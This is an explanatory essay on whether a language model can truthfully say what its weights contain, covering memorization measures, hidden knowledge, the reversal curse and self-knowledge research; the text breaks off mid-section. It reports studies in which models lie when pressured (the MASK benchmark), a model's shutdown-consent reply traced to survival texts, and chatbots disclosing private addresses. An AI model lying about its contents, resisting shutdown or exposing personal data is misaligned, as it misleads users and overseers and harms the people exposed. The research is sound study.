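# Can a language model truthfully answer questions about what its weights contain?

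## What happens when a model is asked about its own contents

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. A private person may later want to know whether the model contains her home address, a songwriter whether it contains one of his lyrics, and a safety official whether it contains working knowledge of a hazardous technical subject. Any of them can type the question into a chat window and get a fluent reply within seconds, but how reliable that reply is depends on how the model produces it.

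### From prompt to answer

The adjusted numbers are the model's weights. They don't change after training unless someone trains the model further. To use the model, a program splits the user's text, called the prompt, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe in *The Files are in the Computer*, the program then copies the input into the first layer of a network, uses the weights to compute its effect on the second layer, and continues through to the last. The temporary numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they depend on the prompt. The calculation ends with a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. For example, "time" gets a high probability after "once upon a". A separate rule picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again.

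In their notation, the model is a function f_θ : V^j → P(V), where θ stands for the weights. It takes a sequence of j tokens from the vocabulary V and returns a probability distribution over V. A second function, g_φ : P(V) → V, picks a token from that distribution. If g always picks the most probable token ("greedy decoding"), the same prompt gives the same output, apart from small hardware effects. Often g instead picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get a yes and then a no from identical weights.

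θ sits in the subscript. The function computes with the weights, but no prompt can hand them over as a thing to be read, and there is no further function that takes θ and returns a list of what it holds. "Is my address in your weights?" goes in as a row of tokens, exactly as a request for a limerick would.

Searching a database for a surname returns every matching record, or an empty result, which shows that there are none. In VISCHER's *The right of access to large language models* (2024), the Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal points out that a language model has no such query. The model only continues the text it is given. It may give a date of birth when prompted with a name, yet fail to give the name when prompted with the date. Inspecting the weights directly is little help. Rosenthal compares them to the pixels of a scanned page, which contain the writing even though nobody could read it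 from the individual pixel values. According to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, even the people who build a model typically don't know which pieces of information it has kept, or where.

Lemley and Cooper also gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". With greedy decoding, the model continued it word for word with the text of the first Harry Potter novel. Asking the same model "Do you contain Harry Potter?" would start a separate computation with different activations, and nothing in the model's design forces its answer to agree with the result of that test.

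Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on how to answer, when to refuse and how to describe itself. Cooper and Grimmelmann credit this second stage, called post-training, with making ChatGPT behave like a conversational chatbot.

### The model and the product around it

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products that each combine a model with software that can feed the model text from elsewhere or block its output. Much of the public alarm about chatbots and home addresses concerns this software.

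In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes a test of Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, with the names of 33 people who are not public figures. Grok returned ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four work addresses. In a dozen more cases it gave details of somebody else. Harrison Dupré thinks Grok was combing through databases on the web, and EPIC, a US privacy organisation, also traces the addresses to data brokers, but the test does not show whether they came from Grok's weights or from a search. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave him an old phone number and an old address of his, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a federal agency in 2016.

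A model's answer sometimes draws on text the user supplied. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Meta's assistant Muse had given a seller's home address to a buyer without the seller's knowledge. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, the seller had typed in the address himself as the pickup location. ChatGPT can also keep information from past conversations and use it in later ones, as *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) explains. If a user's address comes up in a new chat, it may therefore come from an earlier conversation.

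Lemley and Cooper note that a product's filters may withhold a passage from users even though the model has memorized it. Search and stored conversations can also supply text that the weights lack. Anyone who wants to learn about the weights therefore has to switch off search and stored conversations first, and allow for filters.

### Where the words come from

Even with all of that switched off, a reply can have several origins, and they can mix within one sentence.

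The most obvious thing a model can do when asked about an item in its weights is try to recall it. If the prompt contains a name that training tied strongly to an address, the address tokens become the most probable continuation. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced personal contact details and copyrighted text from its training data in this way. But an attempt at recall produces fluent text whether or not there is anything to recall. Rosenthal had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, retell Hansel and Gretel with Donald Trump as the witch. The retelling was smooth because the model could follow the fairy tale, so a high probability for the next word did not indicate a stored fact about Trump. Rosenthal suggests asking many times in varied wording and seeing what stays constant. When he asked for the birthday of the privacy activist Max Schrems, the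 dates varied, but when he used "Maximilian Schrems", 20 of 21 queries agreed on one date. The two versions of the name seem to have had separate associations in the weights.

Training data contains plenty of general writing about AI, from news reports on lawsuits to science fiction, and a model can also assemble a plausible answer about itself from that material alone. The programmer Simon Willison observed in 2023 that a language model has no mechanism for treating "how do you work?" differently from any other question. Post-training has since given models better rehearsed answers, but they still process the question in the same way as any other. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked a model with 52 billion weights whether it consented to being shut down. They then traced which training texts had shaped the reply and found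 that several were about survival.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides a cleaner case. It traced the activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model added 36 and 59. One path computed a rough total while a parallel one worked out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The paper suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic some other way. If the same happens with questions about contents, a model could say "my training data included a broad range of song lyrics" based on newspaper articles about language models.

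Post-training teaches models a third kind of reply. EPIC asked four chatbots whether they could provide someone's home address, and all of them refused, at least at first. Claude replied that this would mean sharing private information without consent. Because the question named nobody, the refusals cannot have depended on what the weights held about any particular person. A similar refusal to a question that does name someone may not depend on what the weights hold about that person either. OpenAI's *How to Ask ChatGPT About Its Features* similarly warns that ChatGPT has not run a check when it replies that it has no access to memory, and advises users to request the action and see whether it works. That advice concerns product features, but it carries over fairly naturally to the contents of the weights.

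The remaining source is more promising because it concerns the model itself. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two small Google models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate components, to examine the activations at the end of each name. One component was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Yellow Submarine" activated the first, and the made-up title "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second.

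These components also affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-name component in the smaller model's chat version, it refused nearly all of 100 questions. Turning up the known-name component could make it invent facts about a player who does not exist. The autoencoders came from the base model, so post-training had apparently repurposed an existing signal. Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude, which declines to answer by default unless recognition of a name suppresses that response. The mechanism misfires when the name is familiar but nothing else about the person is, and Claude makes something up. The familiarity signal gives real information about whether the weights contain the name, but does not establish whether they contain the requested fact, such as the address.

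A reader cannot tell from the wording of a reply which source produced it. Whether any of this counts as introspection is a separate question.

### Three questions that sound alike

A yes-or-no question such as "Do you contain X?" puts X in the prompt. If a woman types her full address and asks whether the model contains it, any later appearance of the address doesn't show that it was in the weights, since the model can copy it from her message.

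Someone who asks a model "What do you contain about X?" wants the material itself. This question suits a model because models work by producing text, and the person can check each piece of the reply against the truth. But the reply is only a sample of what the model contains. It depends on how the question was worded, may include invented material, and has no natural end at which the model has listed everything.

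Answering "yes" to "Do you contain nothing about X?" makes a claim about every possible prompt. A model may lack the woman's street address and still hold her employer and home town, so answering "no" about the address does not justify answering "yes" here. Failed attempts at recall are only weak evidence that a model holds nothing about someone. Rosenthal asked GPT-4o to describe him and got an American film director of the same name. Adding "Zurich" and "lawyer" did not help, and he concluded that the model had no record of him. That conclusion is sensible but could be wrong, since in the Schrems test a longer form of the first name brought out a date that the shorter form had not. Refusals can mislead too. Gemini would not give Novak's phone number when he asked by name, but when he typed in one of his numbers, it correctly named him as the owner. Whether that answer came from weights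 or from search, the earlier refusal did not show what the system could produce.

### True, honest, calibrated

Suppose the songwriter asks whether the model contains his lyric, and it replies, "No, I don't contain it." That reply is true if the weights don't contain the lyric, regardless of how the model produced the reply.

A model's reply is honest if it matches what the model believes. Whether a program can have beliefs is disputed, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition, treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressed to say something else. A lie is then a statement that departs from this belief and is intended to be accepted as true. By this definition, a model can be honest and still be wrong. Ren and colleagues asked 30 models factual questions neutrally, then put them in situations that rewarded a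 false answer. No model they charted was plainly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 and the rates will have changed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that knows the answer will give it honestly.

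If a model contradicts itself when asked neutrally, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief and don't count what it outputs under pressure as a lie. This may well be the usual situation when someone asks a model about its weights, and the reply is then neither honest nor dishonest. They also don't count omissions as lies, so a model can answer "I won't share that" without lying, but "I don't have that" is a lie if the model consistently answers otherwise when asked neutrally.

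Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. If a model attaches 70 percent confidence to a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be true. A model can meet this standard without distinguishing one case from another. Suppose the weights contain the addresses of two in every hundred people who ask about their own. A model that tells each person there is a 2 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its answer doesn't help any of them tell whether their address is in the weights.

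### An address, a lyric and a hazardous subject

If the private person gives her name to a model without web access, it may answer with a street and house number. That answer is right if her address appeared often enough in the training data for the model to learn it. If she has since moved, the answer is wrong about where she lives but still right about the weights, which is what she was asking about. The model may also have made the address up. In a village where most houses stand on one road, an invented address may even get the street right when the weights contain nothing about her. A denial can also be true by luck. Rosenthal expects models to hold personal data on relatively few people, so a trained response of "I don't hold private addresses" will be true for nearly everyone who asks, except the few whose addresses are in the weights.

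The songwriter is better placed because he can compare the model's output with the original. One matching line about love and the stars above could be a guess, but forty words in the right order are very unlikely to be, provided he didn't paste them in himself. A bare "yes" is much weaker evidence. It may be based on a familiar title, and titles and choruses appear on many web pages that omit the second verse, so the answer could be true of the chorus but not of the whole song. If it is based on general text about how developers train models, the model will give the same "yes" for a hit, where it is right, and for an obscure album track, where it is wrong.

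The official has the hardest case, because the answer "I have no detailed knowledge of that subject" reads the same whether it is true, false or true by luck. It is true if the developer kept the material out of training and the model learned nothing equivalent from other texts. It is false if post-training taught the sentence to a model that still has the knowledge. It is true by luck if post-training taught the sentence to a model that never had the knowledge. A detailed answer can also mislead, since a confident technical account may contain errors that only a specialist would catch.

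An answer also need not come from any single text. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, they saw activations representing that Dallas is in Texas, and then others representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. Claude had combined two facts that could have come from unrelated documents. A model might assemble a hazardous procedure from harmless pieces in the same way. It could then correctly say that no document it was trained on contained the procedure, but this wouldn't reassure the official, because the model could still produce it.

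## What it means for weights to contain a text or a fact

It is hard to say whether a model's weights contain a hazardous procedure that the model can assemble but that no training document contained, an address it produces once in two hundred tries, or a lyric it can finish but not begin. Researchers have given "contain" at least four exact meanings, based on how readily the model produces a text, how much difference training on the text made, how many bits the weights save in recording it, and whether the activations favour a fact that the answers never mention. These measures often agree, but they disagree on some ordinary cases.

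### Getting the text out

The usual test is to give the model the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether greedy decoding returns the rest word for word. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how this test can miss a memorized passage. They gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, 50 tokens of a training text. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked another and the output diverged from the original. When they instead sampled from the model's 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole continuation, or about once in six tries.

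They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. Let q be the chance that one sampled continuation matches the original. The chance that n independent samples all miss is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 63 percent. Reaching a chosen probability p requires n tries, where n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q). For p = 95 percent and q = 0.01, that is 299 tries.

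Since the model produces a passage token by token, q is the product of the token probabilities, and it shrinks quickly with length. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, then q = 0.99^50, or about 0.61, and most users will get the passage on the first or second try. At 0.9 per token, q is about 0.005, and it takes about 580 tries to have a 95 percent chance of getting the passage at least once. A casual user would conclude that such a model doesn't contain the passage. Someone who can see the token probabilities can calculate q from one run over the known text, without sampling.

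This definition needs a cutoff. Unless the sampling rule excludes unlikely tokens, every passage has a q above zero, even one nobody has written yet, so some number of tries would produce any passage. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general cutoff. They point out that someone who can check a phone number or credit card number elsewhere can go through many wrong answers to find the right one, so a rate that is harmless for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data.

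A definition of containment must also limit which prompts count. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI by saying that a toothpick infringes too. If you measure its length finely enough and convert the number into binary and then into English, you can find today's front page in the result, provided you know where to look. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model differs from the toothpick because training has made it much better at producing some texts than others.

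They also separate three terms that lawyers and engineers tend to mix up. Extraction happens when a user deliberately gets a model to output a near-exact copy of training data. Regurgitation happens whenever a model outputs such a copy, whether or not anyone wanted it. Memorization is a property of the model itself, and means that someone could reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a particular piece of training data, by prompting or by any other means. Memorization happens during training, while regurgitation and extraction can happen only when the model is used later. They compare this to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans, including the one page in ten that its search previews never show.

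By this account, a successful extraction proves memorization, but a failed one proves little. The account also excludes many outputs that look like copying. For example, ChatGPT once drew Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. No training image showed that scene, so Cooper and Grimmelmann call the picture a new combination of things the model had learned, although Vader's helmet might still raise a copyright objection.

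### With and without the item

A model may also produce a text for reasons that have nothing to do with having seen it. To isolate the effect of training on it, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that had the item in their training data with models that did not. In the form restated by *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), the counterfactual memorization of an item x is

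mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)].

Here S stands for random samples of the training data that include x, and S′ for samples that leave it out. A is the training procedure, L measures how accurately the resulting model handles x, and E is the average over many such models. If models trained on a web page with a woman's address give the right house number 30 percent of the time, and models trained without it do so 2 percent of the time, the page's counterfactual memorization is 0.28.

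Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that excluded common knowledge. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), their experiments used 400 models trained on different subsets of the data, and the items with high scores were generally unusual, such as text in capitals, tables, bulleted lists and passages in several languages.

This measure can give a low score to a text the model can recite. Suppose the songwriter's chorus appears on a thousand web pages and the comparison removes one of those pages. The models trained with and without it will recite the chorus equally well, so the page's score will be close to zero. Removing all thousand pages would give a high score. The result therefore depends on whether "the item" is one document or every document that contains the same words.

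The measure also takes a lot of computation, because it describes what a training procedure does on average over many runs. It would be impractical to retrain a leading commercial model hundreds of times to settle a question about one address. Even Zhang and colleagues worked with models far smaller than GPT-3.

### Counting bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treat memorization as compression. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, because a standard method called arithmetic coding can record a token of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. The 50-token passage with probability 0.99 per token takes less than one bit, and the one with 0.9 per token takes about 7.6. A passage with extraction probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so this measure is so far the extraction probability on another scale.

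The new step is a subtraction. Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model, which stands for what anyone with a general command of the language could predict, and ask how much shorter the description of x becomes when the trained model is available as well:

memorized bits = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

where H is the length of the shortest description. If the reference alone needs 150 bits for a passage and the two together need 8, the trained model holds 142 bits about that passage in particular. Their example of something that should not count is the 31-digit value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic may give all the digits without having stored them.

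To measure how much a model can hold in total, they trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, on random strings of 64 tokens. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits, and each string carried 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As they added strings, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

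If the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion weights, that model can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over those tokens, the capacity is about one bit for every 500 tokens, which is far too little for the weights to hold the whole corpus. This is a large extrapolation, since 8 billion weights is 400 times the size of the largest model in the random-string experiment, but even a large error in the estimate would not change the conclusion.

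A model that is too small to store all its training data can still store a given book. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and storing it takes three bits per token beyond what a reference model could predict. The novel would then take up 300,000 bits, about one part in a hundred thousand of the model's capacity. A company can therefore truthfully say that its model is far too small to contain its training data, even if the model contains a songwriter's entire catalogue.

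When Morris and colleagues moved to real web text with all duplicates removed, small training sets could be extracted completely. As the sets grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell until it matched the rate for passages the models had never seen, so the remaining extractions came from good prediction rather than storage. This result doesn't carry over directly to commercial models, because real training data contains a lot of repeated text, which makes memorization more likely. In some runs, the weights also held some trace of the training passages but not enough to reproduce them. None of the passages could be extracted, yet a test based on the model's probabilities distinguished them from unseen ones almost perfectly (a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing).

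Counting bits also gives a more precise answer to the toothpick example than Cooper and Grimmelmann's. The instructions for measuring and decoding the toothpick would have to be as long as the article, so the toothpick saves nothing. By contrast, the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", which was enough to start Llama 3.1 70B on the first Harry Potter novel, is much shorter than the text it produces. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that the law professor Mark Lemley is not sure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request. In terms of information, the two descriptions differ little, because any compressed file is a set of instructions for rebuilding the original. The law may still treat them differently, and Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy only if the work is easy to extract.

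### Right answers that never come out

A fact can also affect a model's activations without ever reaching its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this and first had to define knowledge. For a given question they pair every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, score both, and compute

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

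The scores can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also be internal, computed by a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations from other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal scores give a clearly higher K than any of the external ones.

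One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

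They repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three open models of seven to nine billion weights. K was 40 percent higher on average with the inside scores, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. They also sampled a thousand answers to each question. For 56 percent of the questions every sample was wrong, so they added the correct answer by hand. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe then ranked this answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any sample.

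So if someone asks a chatbot about herself, even a thousand wrong answers don't establish that the weights lack the right one. But the experiment shows recognition, which takes less information than recall. The researchers supplied the right answer, and the probe only had to prefer it. Picking one name from a hundred candidates takes fewer than seven bits. A probe might also respond to general plausibility, so Gekhman and colleagues chose relations that are hard to guess and compared answers to the same question. It would be wrong to treat every such preference as a stored record, but because the relations are hard to guess, it is difficult to explain all of them by plausibility alone.

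In every setting, asking the models whether a given answer was true also worked better than looking at what they tended to generate. Yes-or-no questions are therefore useful even though they give the model the answer. The woman could ask the model about her own address and a dozen invented ones from the same town, and see whether it consistently rates hers as more likely to be true.

### Things a model doesn't need to store

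Many models will list the fifty American states in alphabetical order or continue a count in Roman numerals. Both texts are extractable with a high q. A model trained without any particular copy of them would reproduce them just as well, so their counterfactual memorization is about zero. A reference model also predicts them so easily that there are hardly any bits left to store.

Software licences look similar, but nobody could work out their wording from general principles. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2-1B for passages that the model completed word for word, and found many, especially licences and other boilerplate. The model can complete a licence because thousands of its training files contain the text, and it could not do so if it had been trained without them.

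A correct guess about a person raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. Suppose someone asks a model for the first language of a private individual called Giulia Rossi, and it correctly answers "Italian". By the extraction test, the prompt has produced a true personal fact about her. By Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the fact even counts as the model's knowledge, since the model ranks Italian above Finnish and Korean. But a model trained without a single page about her would give the same answer with the same confidence, say 90 percent, so the difference in confidence between the two models is zero. The answer comes from what the model has learned about Italian names, so it doesn't show that the weights contain anything about her. She may still find the answer unwelcome, and the same kind of guess would be wrong for a person with an unusual background.

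Her street and house number, however, can't be guessed from her name. The harder a fact is to guess, the more an outsider can learn about the weights from a correct answer.

### Facts that run one way

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts about invented celebrities. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 percent of the time. When the sentences gave the name first, its success at the same task was zero, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity in only 33 percent of those pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not say who her son is.

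The models can do the logic, since they easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) found that models generally infer more from text in the prompt than from text they were trained on, although they can make some reversals from training when the facts belong to a larger structure. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the reversal failure to word order. Models that had seen facts in both orders answered about equally well in both directions.

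Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a model with a billion weights to answer half of the reversed questions, up from almost none, by changing its training data. Another remedy is to hide parts of each sentence during training and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that this works, but success fell to zero when the name the reversed question asked for was never hidden during training. They also found that the activations for the two directions of a fact were far apart. In one of the two kinds of model they examined, a probe could not distinguish steps between a fact and its reverse from steps between unrelated facts. Training seems to have stored the fact twice,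 though the two entries may still be linked in a more complicated way.

Models can sometimes work back from a description to a name by reasoning before they answer. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities and then trained it to write out its reasoning. When asked which free-diver had swum with the Kraken, the model went through names one after another, recalled the description that belonged to each, and rejected those that didn't fit. This works only if the model comes up with the right name and checks it correctly. The results were still well below those of a model with the facts in its prompt.

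It is not quite right to ask whether the weights contain the fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, because GPT-4 could name her when asked who his mother is but could not name him when asked who her son is. The counterfactual score also depends on which of these questions L measures, since training on the sentence makes a large difference to one and none to the other.

### Removed and still completed

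A language model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even when its developers deleted every exact copy of it before training. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens for which the model, given the first half, produced the second half exactly. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 percent of them, depending on its size.

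The researchers attributed this to near-duplicates in the data. Every leftover sequence they looked up had one, which had escaped the deletion because of some small difference. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1 percent of the sequences survived, mostly patterns such as counting.

The researchers then produced the effect deliberately, using recent texts that the models were unlikely to have seen, including part of a newspaper article. They created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text, for example by replacing tokens at regular intervals with random ones. Searching this material for matching passages would not have found the original. Even a model with half a billion weights could recite one of the texts after training on versions in which every second token was random.

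A developer can therefore truthfully say that it removed a text from the training data even though the model can complete that text. For the 40 percent of texts that the models could still complete, deleting the exact wording made no difference, whereas deleting everything similar would have made a large one. The models had therefore not memorized these texts, if memorization is measured by comparing training with and without exact copies. When a developer reports that a text was absent from training, the claim rests on a search and is only as reliable as that search's definition of a match.

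### Choosing before asking

Suppose the songwriter's chorus appears on a thousand sites and a model completes it six times in ten, but produces his second verse only once in two hundred tries. If he asks whether the model contains his song, the answer is yes if a few dozen words are enough, but no if he means the whole text at the first attempt. If he asks whether his own website is the reason the model can produce the chorus, the answer is probably no, since the model would have learned it from the other sites anyway. Better access to its own weights would not help the model choose among these answers, because they answer different questions.

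It seems more sensible to choose a notion by purpose than to insist that a single one is correct. The broadest candidate, Cooper and Grimmelmann's "by any means", doesn't depend on a particular prompt or filter. But without some limit on what information the means may add, it also counts the toothpick, and a limit turns it into one of the narrower notions. The songwriter is harmed when the model outputs his words, so extraction within a stated number of tries suits him. The woman needs a comparison that excludes guesses from her name. The safety official has to consider people who will try thousands of times or examine the activations, so for her a fact counts even if it never appears in ordinary answers.

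The choice of definition also determines who could know the answer. Researchers can test for extraction using only the model's outputs, but they need access to its activations to test for hidden knowledge. Counterfactual memorization depends on how models trained without the item would behave, and most of those models don't exist. Inspecting one set of weights therefore can't settle whether an item is memorized in this sense, and a model asked about it can at best estimate.

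## Whether models can tell what they know from what they do not

If a model can only estimate what its weights contain, the value of its answer depends on how accurate the estimate is. Researchers have mostly tested this more narrowly, by measuring whether a model can tell which factual questions it will answer correctly.

A model can be wrong about whether it knows a fact. It may give a woman's correct street and house number when asked for them, yet answer no when asked whether it knows her address. It may also answer yes and then invent a street. A test of self-knowledge therefore has to record both whether the model's answer was right and whether the model predicted that it would be. Psychologists call the ability to monitor one's own knowledge metacognition.

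### Learning to predict one's own answers

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied models of up to 52 billion weights. They first gave the models multiple-choice questions. When a model only had to pick a lettered option, the probabilities it gave the options matched how often they were correct, and the match was closer in larger models.

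To put a number on calibration, they sorted the predictions by confidence into ten equal groups. In each group they compared the average confidence x with the share y of predictions that turned out right, and then averaged the gaps:

E = (1/10) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|.

A model can have a calibration error of zero even if it gives every case the same 2 percent chance. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

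They then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They trained an extra output on the network to predict the label from the question alone.

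On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions of whether it knew the answer were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task, the AUROC fell to 0.61 and the predictions were too low almost throughout. Adding that task to the training data raised the AUROC there to 0.85. A model that has learned to predict whether it knows the answers to trivia questions may therefore be bad at predicting whether it knows private addresses.

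The predictions also changed with the text in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's predicted chance of knowing the answer was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. This is sensible for a model that has to answer questions, but it means the prediction covers any information available to the model, including the prompt, while the woman is asking only about the weights.

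A further experiment suggests that the models had mostly learned which questions are hard for anybody. Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size, trained on different data, and picked out the trivia questions that only one of them could answer. On average, each model gave scores only five to seven points higher to the questions it alone could answer than to those only the other could answer.

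### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

The components for known and unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found in Google's Gemma models may be one source of such predictions. They also traced how these components affect recall. When the model processes a question about a basketball player, early layers gather the name into the activations at its last token. In later layers, some attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, carry facts about the player to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers turned up the unknown-name component, the heads attended less even to a famous name.

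Anthropic's researchers found that Claude refuses by default because the chat format alone activates components that stand for "can't answer". These components stayed active when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Claude apologised that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, components that stand for a known answer suppressed the "can't answer" components, and Claude answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer components for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

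A familiar name can lead Claude to answer a question when it does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-answer components were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. These effects required unusually strong interventions, and activating the unknown-name components did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, so the researchers have probably found only part of the mechanism.

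Models make poor use of the signal when asked directly what they know. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model the yes-or-no question "Are you sure you know the player…?", completed with a name. The model leaned towards yes even for names it knew nothing about, and amplifying the components shifted its answer only slightly. One could have separated known from unknown names far better using the activations than using the replies.

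Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that even a model's activations may show whether it is recalling an association more than whether its answer is true. They gave Llama 3 8B about 12,000 questions and blocked the flow of information from the name in each question to the end of the prompt. If this changed the prediction a lot, the answer had depended on what the model associated with the name. For example, a model might wrongly give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because his name often appears near the city's. Llama gave 1,406 wrong answers that depended on such associations and 7,381 that depended little on the name.

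Existing detection methods separated unconnected inventions from correct answers quite well, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. For wrong answers that came from associations, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.69, which is close to guessing at the lower end. Training the model to refuse also worked less well for these answers. The model learned to refuse 82 percent of the questions that led to unconnected inventions, but only 33 percent of those where it was following an association.

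Inventions about a private person are often easier to detect, because they tend to have little connection to the name. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia visits, 94 percent of Llama's answers were inventions of this kind. Inventions about a famous songwriter may be harder to detect. The model has plenty of associations with his name and his themes, so a second verse that it made up from them could look much like a remembered one, even in the activations.

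A model may also register that it lacks an answer and respond anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model wrote its first token, they compared its score z for the likeliest token that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest token that would begin an admission of ignorance:

Δ = z(answer) − z(admission).

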